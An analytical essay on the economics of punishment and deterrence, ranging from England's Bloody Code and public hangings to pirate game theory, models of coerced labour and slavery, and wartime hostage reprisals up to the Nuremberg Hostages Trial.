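Raising the severity of punishment (H) can lower its probability (p), although the calculation treats the two as independent. Under English law, theft from a house was a capital crime if the goods were worth 40 shillings or more, and juries often valued them at 39. *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts* (Bindler and Hjalmarsson, 2018) tests whether this leniency was a general pattern, using Old Bailey records from 1772 to 1871. Parliament abolished the death penalty for different offences at different times, so Bindler and Hjalmarsson could compare the change in verdicts for those offences with verdicts for offences whose penalties stayed the same. They also used the American Revolution, which temporarily stopped Britain from transporting convicts. Juries convicted more readily once the penalty was milder, and the effect was large and permanent.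 Hjalmarsson told the American Economic Association that a law making drug trafficking a capital crime might fail to deter for the same reason.

Victims also hesitated to prosecute. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Criminalisation and the eighteenth-century's 'Bloody Code'* describes thieves paying their victims to drop the charge, which was illegal and so left few records. In 1830 bankers from more than 200 towns asked Parliament to end the death penalty for forgery because it was making convictions harder to get.

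Small changes at each step add up. Suppose constables catch 30 per cent of thieves. Under a mild law, victims prosecute 80 per cent of those caught, juries convict 70 per cent of those prosecuted, and every sentence stands. About 17 per cent of thieves then suffer the penalty. Under a capital law, suppose that victims prosecute half, juries convict half, and the king lets 30 per cent of those convicted hang. Only about 2 per cent of thieves hang. Death would have to be more than seven times as bad as the milder penalty to deter equally well. It may well be, but the state gets much less from its severity than Becker's table suggests. (The invented figures also leave out transportation, which many pardoned thieves still suffered.)

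Punishing small crimes severely can also make large ones more attractive. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974), the economist George Stigler used the term "marginal deterrence" for what discourages an offender from committing a more serious crime instead of a lesser one. If the law punishes both minor assault and murder with death, he wrote, the penalties give an attacker no added reason not to kill.

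Suppose robbery and murder both carry the death penalty, which is given a value of 100, and a robber has a 20 per cent chance of hanging if the witness lives but a 10 per cent chance if he kills her. Killing her cuts his expected penalty from 20 to 10. If the penalty for robbery is reduced to 30 and murder still carries death, his expected penalty is 6 if he spares her and 10 if he kills her, so the milder law gives him a reason to let her live.

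Once the English Parliament had made theft punishable by death, it could punish murder more severely only by adding something to death. *Hanging Not Punishment Enough*, a pamphlet of 1701, argued that hanging was too mild, and in 1731 George Ollyffe proposed crueller deaths for the worst criminals. The Murder Act of 1751 denied murderers burial and required officials to give their bodies to surgeons for dissection or hang them in chains.

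Stigler also pointed out that convicting innocent people encourages crime. In the terms used here, it raises q, so obeying the law offers less protection. A government that hangs people on weak evidence to keep p high may therefore gain very little deterrence.

### Certainty, severity and the death penalty in modern research

Becker knew that judges and some early statistical studies had found offenders more responsive to the chance of conviction than to the size of the penalty. In his model, this means that offenders like risk and would rather face a 1 per cent chance of a penalty of 500 than a 50 per cent chance of a penalty of 10. He therefore did not recommend pushing the chance of conviction, p, towards zero for such people. A simpler explanation is that people ignore small risks or don't know how large those risks are. If thieves treat any chance below 2 per cent as zero, the rare,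 severe penalty in the table deters none of them, while the mild one has its full effect.

Better reasoning might not reduce cruelty, because people who estimated small risks accurately and had no liking for risk would be easier to control with rare but savage punishments. Part of the practical case for mild punishment depends on offenders misjudging small risks or liking to take them.

Tyler (2024), reviewing research on how people perceive the risk of punishment, ranks the likelihood of punishment as the most important influence on behaviour, followed by its speed and then its severity. Nagin argues in *Deterrence* that the evidence supports a deterrent effect from the chance of being caught, rather than from the certainty of the punishment that follows. Durlauf and Nagin find large effects of certainty in a range of settings and little evidence that harsher penalties add much. The US National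 Institute of Justice likewise advises that even draconian penalties deter poorly when criminals see little chance of being caught, but it drew that advice from an essay by Nagin, so it is not independent evidence. The research suggests that Beccaria was right about certainty, but most of it compares modern penalties, such as shorter and longer prison terms, and nobody has tested how hanging thieves would affect theft today.

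Research on execution itself is much weaker. The National Research Council's *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012) reviewed more than three decades of American studies. Some concluded that executions saved many lives, some that they increased murder, and others that they had no effect. The report concluded that none of these studies could show how, if at all, capital punishment affects homicide rates, and it advised policymakers not to use these studies.

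The committee's main objection was that none of the studies accounted for the severity of the other punishments for murder. A potential murderer who doesn't face execution still faces a long prison sentence, perhaps for life, so the studies needed to measure how much execution adds to the deterrent effect of prison. They also relied on guesses about what potential murderers believed about the risk of execution. Only 15 per cent of people sentenced to death in the United States since 1976 had been executed, and the committee doubted that a potential murderer could work out his own chances. It stressed that a lack of good evidence doesn't favour either side. Its verdict also has little bearing on Tyburn, London's old place of execution, where hangings were frequent and public and took place soon after the trial.

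### Behind the prison wall

In 1751 the novelist and magistrate Henry Fielding complained that condemned men rode to Tyburn like heroes. He proposed executing them soon after conviction and out of the crowd's sight, because he thought people would imagine something worse than what they saw at public hangings. In 1783 the London authorities ended the procession to Tyburn and began hanging people outside Newgate prison, but the crowds still came. After watching a husband and wife hang in 1849, Dickens wrote to *The Times* that the crowd's behaviour was worse than he had thought possible, and called for executions inside prisons.

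A royal commission that sat from 1864 to 1866 could not agree on whether to abolish the death penalty, but it recommended ending public executions. Some opponents of hanging disliked this compromise because they expected the penalty to last longer if nobody had to watch it. During the 1868 debate on the bill, the philosopher John Stuart Mill, then a member of Parliament, defended hanging for murder. He said that death frightens people far more than its pain warrants, while a life of hard labour is worse than it looks. Beccaria had claimed almost the reverse about the two punishments, though both men wanted punishment to cause as much fear as possible with the least suffering.

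The Capital Punishment Amendment Act became law on 29 May 1868, three days after the last public hanging in England. It required officials to hang murderers inside the prison and bury them there. Recorded homicide rates in England and Wales fell over the rest of the century. This is evidence that ending public hangings did not greatly weaken deterrence, although other changes may have hidden a small loss.

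Once executions moved indoors, the public no longer saw the prisoner die, and he could no longer win their sympathy. The Act kept some publicity so that people would still learn that the state had carried out its threat. A surgeon had to certify the death, a coroner held an inquest, and the authorities published the results. Prison officials also raised a black flag to tell the people outside that the hanging was over.

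## Pain used for profit by pirates and slave owners, 1650 to 1865

Pirates raised a black flag before an attack, hoping that they would not have to kill anyone. In the early eighteenth century the pirates of the Atlantic and the Caribbean often had far more men and guns than the merchant ships they chased, but a battle could still kill some of them, damage their ship or sink the prize with its cargo. The economist Peter Leeson argues in *Pirational choice* (2010) that they avoided most battles by offering every ship the same terms: they would spare a crew that surrendered and kill one that resisted.

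### Surrender or die

Leeson describes this as a game with two moves. First the merchant crew resists or surrenders. Then the pirates, who nearly always win, kill the crew or spare it. He ranks the four outcomes for each side, from best (1st) to worst (4th).

| The merchant crew | The pirates | Rank for the crew | Rank for the pirates |
|---|---|---|---|
| resists | spare it | 1st | 4th |
| surrenders | spare it | 2nd | 1st |
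| resists | kill it | 3rd | 3rd |
| surrenders | kill it | 4th | 2nd |

The crew would most like to resist and still receive mercy, since by resisting it might get away. For the same reason, it would rather die after a fight than after a surrender. The pirates would most like the crew to surrender and then to spare it, which saves them a battle and gives them a reputation among future victims for sparing crews that surrender. If a crew resists, the pirates would rather kill it than spare it, because sparing it would teach other ships that resistance is safe.

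In this game, the pirates move after the crew, and they prefer to spare a crew that surrenders and kill one that resists. The crew can work this out, so it surrenders, because being spared after surrendering is its second-best outcome and being killed after resisting is its third-best. This is the only equilibrium in which each side would be willing to carry out its plan when the time came.

Killing a beaten crew was risky for pirates, because sailors who expected to die might attack their captors and injure one or two of them. Leeson thinks pirates gained more than they lost once later crews heard about the killings, as would a commander with more towns to take.

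Pirates needed a reputation for mercy as much as one for cruelty, because crews who expected to be harmed even if they surrendered would have had a reason to fight. Most sailors lost little by surrendering, because the cargo belonged to someone else.

Much of Leeson's evidence comes from newspapers. In June 1718 the *Boston News-Letter* reported that pirates had butchered crews that resisted, and that sailors were now too frightened to fight them. In 1723 it printed the rules of Edward Low's crew, which promised quarter, or mercy, to anyone who asked for it. William Snelgrave, a slave trader whom pirates captured, wrote that they gave no quarter to a captain who tried to defend his ship, but let no one mistreat prisoners once they had granted it. A British law of 1721 tried to force armed merchant ships to resist, evidently because the government thought their crews gave up too easily.

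The flag let sailors distinguish pirates from Spanish coast guards, who also seized foreign merchant ships in the Caribbean. Resisting the coast guards was less dangerous because they had no legal right to slaughter a crew that asked for quarter. In 1718 Captain William Wyer asked his men whether they would defend the ship against an approaching vessel. They said they would stand by him if it was Spanish but would not fight pirates. The vessel was Blackbeard's, and they abandoned ship because they thought his crew would murder them. This supports Leeson's claim that pirates frightened sailors out of fighting, though it also suggests that Wyer's men had little faith in the promise of mercy.

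Pirates already faced hanging, so flying the Jolly Roger added no risk for them, but coast guards who flew it risked being hanged as pirates. Some coast guards flew it anyway, and Leeson infers that merchant crews sometimes resisted real pirates because they mistook them for coast guards posing as pirates.

### Torture for hidden or destroyed loot

Pirates could easily see a ship open fire, but not what its captain had hidden or thrown overboard. Leeson argues that one of their two reasons for torturing captives was to find hidden valuables, which could bring an immediate profit. A 1723 newspaper reported that Low's men burned some captives' fingers to the bone with lighted matches to make them say where their money was, and took about a thousand pistoles (gold coins) from passengers and others.

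Pirates' other reason for torture was to warn future captives. Torturing a man who had destroyed valuables could not bring them back, so it made sense only as a warning. One captain hung a bag of 11,000 moidores (Portuguese gold coins) from his cabin window and cut the rope when Low captured him. A colonial governor reported that Low cut off the captain's lips, broiled them in front of him and then murdered the whole crew of thirty-two.

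Newspapers spread pirates' reputations for both cruelty and fair dealing, at no cost to the pirates. The *News-Letter* reported that pirates had treated a captain called Mac Clenan barbarously for hiding his money. It also reported that Henry Jennings's crew had taken twenty gallons of rum from another captain and given him young pigs worth more than the rum.

Pirates sometimes punished people who had hidden nothing. A letter of 1670 describes buccaneers, raiders who sometimes had a government's permission, roasting a woman on a baking stone for not revealing money they had only imagined. Leeson points out that pirates had to avoid making this mistake too often, since it raised q.

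### How well the pirate model fits

The result depends on Leeson's assumption that pirates gain more in reputation by killing crews that resist than they lose by doing so. Suppose they lose 2 by killing a beaten crew. If they gain 5 in reputation, they will kill, and the next crew should surrender. If they gain only 1, they will let the crew go, and crews that know this will resist. The game cannot establish which figure is right. The pirate captain Bartholomew Roberts said his motto was "a merry Life and a short one", and a man who expects to die soon gains little by frightening next year's victims. Leeson reads the motto as a way of seeming too reckless to provoke. If Roberts meant it, though, reputation is a weaker explanation for the killings.

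In equilibrium, every crew surrenders and nobody dies. But Roberts's crew killed every survivor they found on a Dutch ship that had fought them for four hours. Some ships may have resisted because they were unsure about the flag, but that doesn't explain why Low murdered thirty-two people, most of whom probably had nothing to do with the gold. Leeson treats these murders as a punishment for resistance, and the captain had certainly resisted, but a sailor who heard about them would learn that his own obedience might not save him.

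Blackbeard fits the model better. According to the historian Angus Konstam, he had not killed anyone before his last battle, and Leeson concludes that his reputation made killing unnecessary. But if Konstam is right, Blackbeard did not earn that reputation by killing. It came partly from his huge beard and the lighted matches under his hat, and probably partly from what other pirates had done.

The sources make these claims hard to check. One of the most important, *A General History of the Pyrates*, is by an unknown writer who called himself Captain Johnson, and some of its stories are false. Many newspaper reports came from captives, and a captain who had given up his employers' cargo without firing a shot had good reason to exaggerate the pirates' cruelty. Leeson calls his history "unavoidably conjectural" and says he fills gaps in the record with economic logic. That may be a sensible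 way to write about illiterate criminals, but the parts he fills in can't be used as evidence for that logic.

Some of the cruelty looks more like entertainment. In "the sweat", a prisoner had to run round a mast for about ten minutes while a violin played a jig and some twenty-five pirates jabbed him with swords, forks and penknives. Leeson accepts that a few pirates hurt people for fun but thinks that most torture served profit. Revenge may also have mattered, since nearly a fifth of the pirate ships in a sample of 44 had names referring to it. Commonplace's *Capitalists of the Caribbean*, a review of Leeson's book on pirates, suggests that he relies too heavily on economic self-interest. His case is strongest on surrender, since newspapers, captives' memoirs and an Act of Parliament all suggest that crews were unwilling to fight, and weaker on torture, since the same cruelty could serve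 profit, revenge or amusement.

### Pain in a labour contract

Employers also have trouble telling what the people they threaten have done. An overseer can weigh a basket of cotton, but he may not know whether a light one is due to idleness, illness or a poor row of plants. The economist Michael Chwe (1990) used a model of this problem in *Why Were Workers Whipped?* to show that threatening pain can be rational, and that the pain falls on people with bad alternatives.

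Suppose that working hard causes a worker 4 units of tiredness and discomfort and lowers the chance of bad output from 0.6 to 0.2. The employer sees only the output, so he pays a bonus when it is good and inflicts pain when it is bad. Working hard cuts the worker's chance of losing the bonus and suffering the pain by 0.4. To make the effort worthwhile, the bonus and the pain must therefore add up to at least 4 / 0.4, or 10 units. This is the same condition that the besieged town faced, with C at 4, p at 0.6 and q at 0.2.

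How the employer divides the 10 between bonus and pain depends on the worker's outside option, which is what she would have if she refused the job. She has no money to pay a fine, so her wage can't fall below zero. With a bonus of 10 and no pain, she gets 8 on average, less 4 for her effort, which leaves her with 4. If hurting her costs him nothing, he saves 0.8 on average each time he replaces one unit of bonus with one unit of pain. She loses 1, made up of 0.8 in pay and 0.2 in pain. He can keep doing this until the job leaves her no better off than her outside option, so the cheapest scheme uses pain of 4 minus the outside option.

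| Outside option | Bonus for good output | Pain for bad output | Average pay | Average pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| −6 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2 |

A worker's outside option is below zero when refusing the job leads to something worse than having nothing, such as capture by armed men with dogs. A worker in that position will work hard for no pay.

All the workers in the table work hard, because the incentive is just large enough. A fifth of them still produce bad output, and in the lower two rows the employer hurts them for it even though they worked as hard as he wanted. He may know this, but if he stopped punishing bad output, the others would have less reason to work hard.

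An employer who can judge effort more accurately needs to inflict less pain. If an inspector recognised both diligence and idleness correctly nine times in ten, bonus and pain would need to add up to only 5. With an outside option of −6, the employer would inflict pain of 5 on a tenth of the workers instead of 10 on a fifth, and average pain would fall from 2 to 0.5. If the inspector never made a mistake, the threat would work without hurting anyone.

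### Slaves and factory children

The model broadly fits slavery, since slaves had terrible alternatives and their owners whipped them. Solomon Northup, a free man from New York whom kidnappers sold into slavery in 1841, described a Louisiana cotton plantation in *Twelve Years a Slave* (1853). Each evening the slaves brought their cotton for weighing, and those who had picked too little could expect a whipping. Good pickers had a reason to hold back, because anyone who exceeded the set amount could expect a higher target the next day. But Northup wrote that Patsey, the best picker on the plantation, had a back covered with scars, which he blamed on her owner's lust and his wife's jealousy. The model can't explain this abuse, because Patsey picked more than enough cotton.

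The bottom row of the table also omits rewards, although many owners rewarded slaves and some freed them. In *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, Fenoaltea (1984) attributes the variation to whether the work mainly takes effort or care. Fear may make a man dig faster, but it is a poor way to get him to tend a vineyard or keep honest accounts. Fenoaltea uses this difference to explain how owners treated and freed slaves in mining, industry, farming and services, both in antiquity and in the Americas.

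Chwe also applied his model to the Industrial Revolution, when employers beat child workers but not adults. In his model, children had worse alternatives. An adult could leave a master who hit him and look for other work, while a child who left might have to go home to parents who needed the wages. *Violence in Incentives*, the working-paper version of Chwe's article, cites an earlier study of these beatings by the economist Clark Nardinelli, who argued that a mill that beat children would have to pay them more to compensate. That might happen if children or their parents could choose freely between mills, but it is hard to believe that a mill would have to pay more to a child with nowhere else to go.

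Children may also have been easier to frighten. The political economist Chris Blattman argues that rebel groups and small firms don't control a state, so they can't use the law to make leaving worse. Instead, they use beatings, indoctrination and threats to hunt down runaways, and he thinks these methods work better on children. It would be hard to tell this explanation from Chwe's by looking at who was beaten, because a child who wrongly believes she can't leave behaves much like one who can't.

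### Employers who make refusal worse

In Chwe's model, the employer can't change the worker's outside option. In *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2010) let him pay to make it worse. They call anything he buys for this purpose "guns", including guards, influence over the courts and actual guns. They point out that Chwe described forcing someone to work as changing what she gets if she refuses, but didn't let the employer do this in his model.

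In the example above, an employer who pushes a worker's outside option from 4 to −6 cuts her average pay from 8 to zero, which makes it worth spending up to 8 on guards. The worker loses 10, so even if the guards were free, the two would be worse off by 2 in total, which equals the average pain he inflicts. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude more generally that coercion makes people work harder but always lowers total welfare, because it is an inefficient way of moving income from workers to employers.

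Pain can have the opposite effect when the employer can't change the worker's outside option. If that option is worth zero and hard work adds 6 to the average value of output, a bonus alone would cost the employer 8, so he would not encourage hard work. A bonus of 6 with pain of 4 costs him 4.8, which leaves him 1.2 better off and the worker no worse off. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that coercion usually increases efficiency in Chwe's model. The two models give different results because one takes the worker's bad alternatives as given, while in the other the employer pays to create them. The second assumption is much closer to the truth for slavery, since slave owners relied on patrols, courts and laws they had helped create.

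Acemoglu and Wolitzky also find that more productive employers coerce more. These employers want more effort, so they would have to pay bonuses more often, and they save more by making refusal worse for the worker. Slave markets therefore make slaves worse off by moving them towards owners who gain more from coercion. The model may also explain why gang labour disappeared from the American South after slavery ended, which puzzled the historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman, who had argued that Southern slavery was productive. If gang labour was productive partly because slaves couldn't refuse to join gangs, it would not have survived once workers could refuse.

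A shortage of workers can increase or reduce forced labour. It raises the price of what workers produce, which makes it more profitable to force them to work, but it also gives them better places to run to, which makes them harder to force. Some historians argue that serfdom in western Europe declined after the Black Death because serfs could find better work elsewhere, particularly in towns. In eastern Europe, however, forced labour increased as the population fell. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that the shortage there raised farm prices more than it improved workers' alternatives.

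### The boatmen who paid to be whipped

Chwe also discussed the dangers of rational-choice modelling, which assumes that people act rationally. One danger is that a careless reader could see consent in the last row of the table, where the worker "accepts" pain and no pay because refusing would be worse.

Some economists have even claimed that workers hired someone to whip them. When a team pulls a boat, nobody can easily tell who is slacking, so in theory every member could gain by paying a man to punish idlers. The standard example is a group of Chinese boatmen said to have done this. The Big Questions' *Amazon's Bargemen* (2014) retold the story as fact in a defence of Amazon's labour standards.

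In *Did Chinese laborers on the Yangtze pay someone to whip them?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman traces the story in his title to the economist Steven Cheung. As a refugee in wartime Guangxi, Cheung travelled on a boat that men dragged with ropes while an overseer stood by with a whip. His mother told him that the men had hired the overseer themselves. Cheung repeated this to a colleague in 1970 and later tried to persuade him not to publish it, but it appeared in an economics journal in 1975. Other writers moved the boat to the Yangtze and added an American lady who objected to the whipping, and she later became a titled English woman. In 2015 an article in the *Journal of Political Economy* quoted Cheung as telling a version with the English woman, but the page it cited mentioned neither her nor the Yangtze.

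Gelman argues that a parable can illustrate a theory but can't support it, and that economists have presented this one as evidence. Cheung has said that his mother may have made the story up. He remembers the man with the whip, but the only evidence that the boatmen hired the man is what Cheung's mother told him when he was seven.

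## Hostages and reprisal killings up to the Geneva Conventions of 1949

For most of history, a hostage was usually someone whom one party to an agreement gave to the other as a pledge. Many rulers handed over their own children, who were to suffer if their parents broke the agreement. By the Second World War, the word more often meant a civilian whom an army had seized and might shoot for something a stranger did.

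### Children as pledges

When Carthage made peace with Rome in 201 BC, it had to hand over a hundred hostages aged between 14 and 30, chosen by the Roman general Scipio. If the Carthaginians had chosen, they might have sent young men whom their leading families could spare. In 188 BC Antiochus III, whose empire stretched across much of the Near East, had to give twenty hostages, including his son, and replace them every three years.

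The hostages could be killed if their own side broke the treaty or if they ran away. In 212 BC hostages from Tarentum and Thurii, two Greek cities in southern Italy, escaped from Rome. The Romans caught them, flogged them and threw them off a cliff. According to the historian Livy, this enraged both cities, and a group of young nobles soon let Rome's enemy Hannibal into Tarentum. By killing the hostages, Rome had carried out its threat but lost its means of putting pressure on their families.

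Medieval rulers gave hostages to guarantee treaties, truces and even debts. Kosto (2012), in *Hostages in the Middle Ages*, finds that people often broke these agreements but that the holders rarely executed the hostages. Even a small chance of losing an heir might have restrained some fathers. Holders could also keep a hostage for years or maim him. In 1014 the Danish prince Cnut held English hostages whose people had gone back to their old king. He put the hostages ashore alive after cutting off their hands, ears and noses.

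Hostages were useful for display as well as for threats. Bennett and Weikert (2016), in *The State of Play*, describe how King William of Scotland gave two daughters to King John of England in 1209. John took them around with his court, where everyone could see that William had submitted to him.

In 1152 King Stephen of England was besieging a castle at Newbury. Its lord, John Marshal, asked for a truce and gave his son William, who was about five, as a hostage, then used the truce to bring in men and food. When Stephen threatened to hang the boy, his father replied that he still had the hammer and anvil to make better sons. Stephen's men took William to the gallows, but the king could not go through with the hanging, which would not have opened the castle anyway. William later governed England as regent. This story comes from a poem that his family commissioned some seventy years later,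 so the father's reply may be an invention. If he did say it, he may have been pretending that the threatened harm meant little to him, and he may also have guessed that Stephen was too kind to kill a child.

King John was less merciful than Stephen. Welsh princes gave him hostages in 1211, and when the princes rebelled the next summer, he hanged 28 of the hostages at Nottingham. Unlike Stephen, he held many others, from English barons as well as the Welsh, so he could kill some and still threaten the families of the rest. The hangings did not end the revolt. In Magna Carta, in 1215, John had to promise to return the Welsh hostages he still held, including a son of the leading Welsh prince, and those his English subjects had given him.

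### Hostages on both sides

A father who gives a son as a pledge has made a promise he can usually keep. When an army seizes people instead, they have made no such promise and may have no influence over whoever is about to break the peace. Seized prisoners can still restrain both sides in a war if each side holds some.

In November 1642, early in the English Civil War, royalist soldiers captured John Lilburne, a captain in Parliament's army. The king's side prepared to try him and two other officers for treason, which carried the death penalty. Lilburne's wife Elizabeth appealed to Parliament, and on 17 December it declared that it would do to royalist prisoners whatever the king's judges did to these three. The trial stopped, and the following May the king exchanged Lilburne for royalist prisoners.

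Parliament had raised K, the king's loss from carrying out his threat, because he would now also lose men of his own if he hanged Lilburne. The restraint depended on each side holding prisoners the other wanted back. Parliament had less to fear from retaliation after beating the royalists twice, and in 1648 it shot two royalist commanders on the evening Colchester surrendered. It had also excluded Irish Catholics who fought for the king in England or Wales from the bargain, ordering its soldiers in 1644 to give them no quarter.

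The Lieber Code, which the United States issued to its army in 1863, defined a hostage as a person accepted as a pledge for an agreement and said that hostages had become rare. It allowed retaliation only as "protective retribution", never as "mere revenge", and required a careful inquiry into what the enemy had done. That July, President Lincoln ordered that a Confederate prisoner be executed for every Union soldier the Confederates killed in violation of the laws of war. This was a threat of reprisal, meaning harm inflicted in answer to an enemy's act and presented as a way to prevent its repetition. Lincoln did not carry out the threat after Confederate troops massacred black soldiers at Fort Pillow in 1864.

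### Civilians in place of soldiers

When the German states invaded France in 1870, they defeated its main armies within weeks, but irregular fighters called francs-tireurs kept shooting at soldiers and cutting railway lines. The Germans made prominent local men ride on locomotives, so that anyone who derailed a train would kill Frenchmen. After irregulars blew up a railway bridge at Fontenoy in January 1871, the Germans burned the village and heavily fined the whole region. This was collective punishment, or harm done to a group for the acts of some of its members.

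The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbade punishing a population collectively for the acts of individuals unless it was jointly responsible for them. The regulations did not mention hostages, and an army could always claim that a village shared responsibility.

German troops made that claim repeatedly when they invaded Belgium in August 1914. They killed about 6,400 civilians there and in northern France by October, 674 of them in the town of Dinant. Officers said that francs-tireurs were firing on their men. The historians John Horne and Alan Kramer later concluded that there had been almost no such resistance for the killings to deter, and that nervous soldiers had often mistaken shots from their own side or from enemy regular troops for civilian fire.

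### Serbia in 1941

Germany conquered Yugoslavia in April 1941, and by late summer two rival movements were attacking its troops in Serbia: the Partisans, led by the Communist Josip Broz Tito, and the royalist Chetniks, led by Draža Mihailović. Field Marshal Wilhelm List, who commanded German forces in the region, asked for more soldiers, but his superiors told him to use harsher methods instead. An instruction of 23 July, quoted on the history website PHDN, had already required army group commanders to keep order with "appropriate draconic measures" rather than ask for extra security troops. Becker similarly explained the harsh punishments of the Bloody Code as a way to employ fewer policemen.

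On 16 September Wilhelm Keitel, the head of the armed forces command, signed an order covering all the occupied territories. The Supreme Command of the Armed Forces' *Communist Insurrection in occupied territories* (1941) required commanders to treat every act of resistance as Communist, whatever the circumstances. It set the death of 50 to 100 Communists as suitable atonement for one German soldier's life. Keitel reasoned that human life often counted for nothing in these countries, so only unusual severity would deter people. He rejected mild punishments accompanied by threats of harsher ones. He also thought clever propaganda would stop the killings from turning well-disposed people against Germany.

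General Franz Böhme, whom Hitler had put in charge of crushing the revolt in Serbia, turned this into a fixed rule of 100 deaths for each soldier killed and 50 for each one wounded. In October, after an ambush near Topola killed about 21 soldiers, he told officials to pick 2,100 prisoners from concentration camps, "primarily Jews and Communists", according to the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for NMT 7* (1948). These prisoners were already in the camps and could not have helped the ambush. Deterrence was often a pretext for murders the Germans wanted to commit anyway. In the Soviet Union too, German killing squads classed Jews as partisans to justify massacring them, according to EHNE, an online encyclopaedia of European history.

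At the end of September, guerrillas attacked the small town of Gornji Milanovac, killing ten German soldiers and wounding 26, and then captured the rest of the garrison. A German officer sent to burn the town held off at first because he hoped to exchange local hostages for the captured men, but Böhme sent the officer's battalion back to burn it. Böhme's rule of 100 executions for each German killed and 50 for each wounded required 2,300 deaths.

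The army could not find enough people around Gornji Milanovac, so it went to Kragujevac, a city 37 kilometres away. On 21 October soldiers machine-gunned men and boys there in groups. Historians now put the dead at nearly 2,800, including 144 high-school students. According to a German report, nobody had attacked German soldiers in the city, and the victims included some of the Germans' informers. Keitel had promised a deterrent, but Böhme had told his men, many of them Austrians, that they were avenging the soldiers who died fighting Serbia in 1914.

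### Rome in 1944

*Repression from Two Sides* describes ten executions for an attack as standard German practice in Italy. On 23 March 1944, partisans in Rome set off a bomb beside a column of German policemen and killed 33. The next day, SS men took prisoners to the Ardeatine caves outside the city and shot 335 of them, about 75 of whom were Jews. Ten for each policeman killed would have been 330, but the SS had brought five extra prisoners and killed them too.

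The German command then announced that it was determined to crush the partisans, that it had ordered ten deaths for each German killed, and that its men had already carried out the order. It had not first offered to spare the prisoners if the bombers surrendered. The announcement could still frighten people planning another attack, but nobody could have saved these 335 people by complying.

### Whether the killings reduced resistance

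Under collective reprisals, obeying does little to make any one person safer. Suppose a district has 10,000 men, and the army shoots 100 of them at random for every soldier guerrillas kill. If the guerrillas kill ten soldiers, each man has a 10 per cent chance of being shot, whether or not he helped them. A man who prevented one of the soldiers' deaths would save 100 men, but his own risk would fall by only one percentage point, and the guerrillas might kill him for informing. In the terms used for the besieged town, p and q are nearly equal, and he might even be safer if he joined the guerrillas.

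The threat of reprisals works better on people who care about the whole district. After the massacres at Kragujevac and Kraljevo, Mihailović decided that attacking Germans would only get more Serbs killed, and he cut back his operations. When Communists killed the German commander in Nantes in October 1941, the Germans shot 48 hostages. Charles de Gaulle, who led the Free French from London, then told people in occupied France not to kill Germans for the time being, because the enemy could easily retaliate.

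Tito's Partisans went on fighting. In a letter that historians often quote, his colleague Edvard Kardelj argued that reprisals would be useful because they would drive undecided villages into the war. A leader who believes reprisals help his side won't be deterred by more of them. The same massacres therefore restrained one movement and helped the other recruit. They also widened the split between the two, which made it easier for the Germans to fight the Partisans.

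The revolt in Serbia had largely collapsed by the end of 1941, after the Germans shot 20,000 to 30,000 civilians. Terror may have contributed, but the Germans had also brought in reinforcements, and the Chetniks and Partisans had begun fighting each other. Some German officers thought the shootings were doing harm. At Kraljevo, soldiers had killed the Serbian workers of a factory that made aircraft for Germany. Guerrillas who had treated German prisoners humanely began to shoot them. The army halved Böhme's ratio in February 1943 and dropped it later that year. In France, the German military commander, Otto von Stülpnagel, objected to mass shootings and resigned in February 1942.

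German forces burned thousands of villages in occupied Belarus, but far more in some places than in others. They destroyed 210 villages and killed 8,097 people in Liozno district, compared with 12 villages and 349 people in Stowbtsy, which had a similar population, terrain and access to railways. Zhukov (2017), in *External Resources and Indiscriminate Violence*, used archival reports of individual incidents to compare German reprisals after different kinds of partisan attack. Reprisals increased when Soviet partisans killed Germans. When the partisans concentrated on railways, the Germans carried out fewer reprisals, burned fewer houses and killed fewer people.

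Zhukov's explanation is that an army supplied from home loses little by killing local peasants. Once partisans cut the railway, the army has fewer troops and less fuel to spare for reprisals, and it needs peasants to repair the track, so they become "more valuable alive than dead". Diodotus made much the same argument about cities that paid tribute. Partisans choose their targets, so the two kinds of attack may have occurred in different sorts of places, though Zhukov reports that he still found the same result when he tried to account for this.

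Many German massacres in Italy may not have been part of a strategy. Bertazzini and Giorcelli (2022), in *The Economics of Civilian Victimization*, compared towns that suddenly came within 40 kilometres of an active front with towns whose position relative to the front had not changed. Collective killings became ten times as likely when the front arrived, while killings of selected individuals did not increase. The rise was concentrated away from the divisional headquarters that policed the soldiers, and collective killings were relatively rare where partisans were more active. Loss of control over soldiers fits this pattern better than a strategy aimed mainly at suppressing partisans, which one would expect to produce more massacres in those places.

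Neither study measures whether reprisals reduced later attacks. That would require comparing similar places after similar attacks, where the army carried out reprisals in some and not in others. The evidence from commanders and resistance leaders suggests that the effect depended heavily on whose deaths those leaders cared about.

### The Hostages Trial

In 1947 an American tribunal at Nuremberg began trying List and other generals for killing hostages in south-eastern Europe. Böhme killed himself before the arraignment. The judges called the killing of innocent people for another's crime "a barbarous relic of ancient times", but ruled that it was not always illegal (United Nations War Crimes Commission, *The Hostages Trial*, 1949).

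The judges reasoned that they had to apply the law as it stood when the generals acted. No treaty expressly dealt with hostages taken to keep an occupied population quiet, so they turned to custom. The American and British army manuals appeared to allow killing such hostages as a last resort. The judges also held that an occupier had the same rights and duties whether or not its invasion was a crime. They found that most of the guerrillas in the case were not lawful combatants, so the Germans could lawfully execute them after capture.

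The judges distinguished between hostages, whom an army holds as a guarantee against future attacks, and "reprisal prisoners", whom it kills for attacks that have already happened. It could shoot either only under strict conditions:

- It had to try other measures beforehand, such as curfews and identity cards.
- It had to give public warning.
- It could not shoot anyone if it caught the attackers.
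- The victims had to come from a community that had taken part in the offence, actively or passively.
- The number killed could not be excessive.
- A court normally had to confirm that the army had met the conditions.

Several of these conditions would also make the threat more effective, so the law as the judges described it came close to allowing the killings most likely to deter attacks. A warning gives people a chance to comply, and sparing them when the army catches the culprit lowers q. The judges also pointed out that shooting people from somewhere else would not deter the community where the attack took place.

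The killings after the Topola ambush failed nearly every test. The victims came from camps elsewhere, no court had heard the case, and there was no evidence that the people of Topola had supported the attackers. The judges called it "plain murder" and held that a fixed ratio for reprisal killings was illegal in itself, because it looked more like revenge than deterrence. When List argued that he had protested and had lacked troops, the judges answered that an occupier without enough troops could withdraw. They convicted eight of the ten remaining defendants, as the Jewish Virtual Library records, and sentenced List and one other to life imprisonment, though List was free by the end of 1952.

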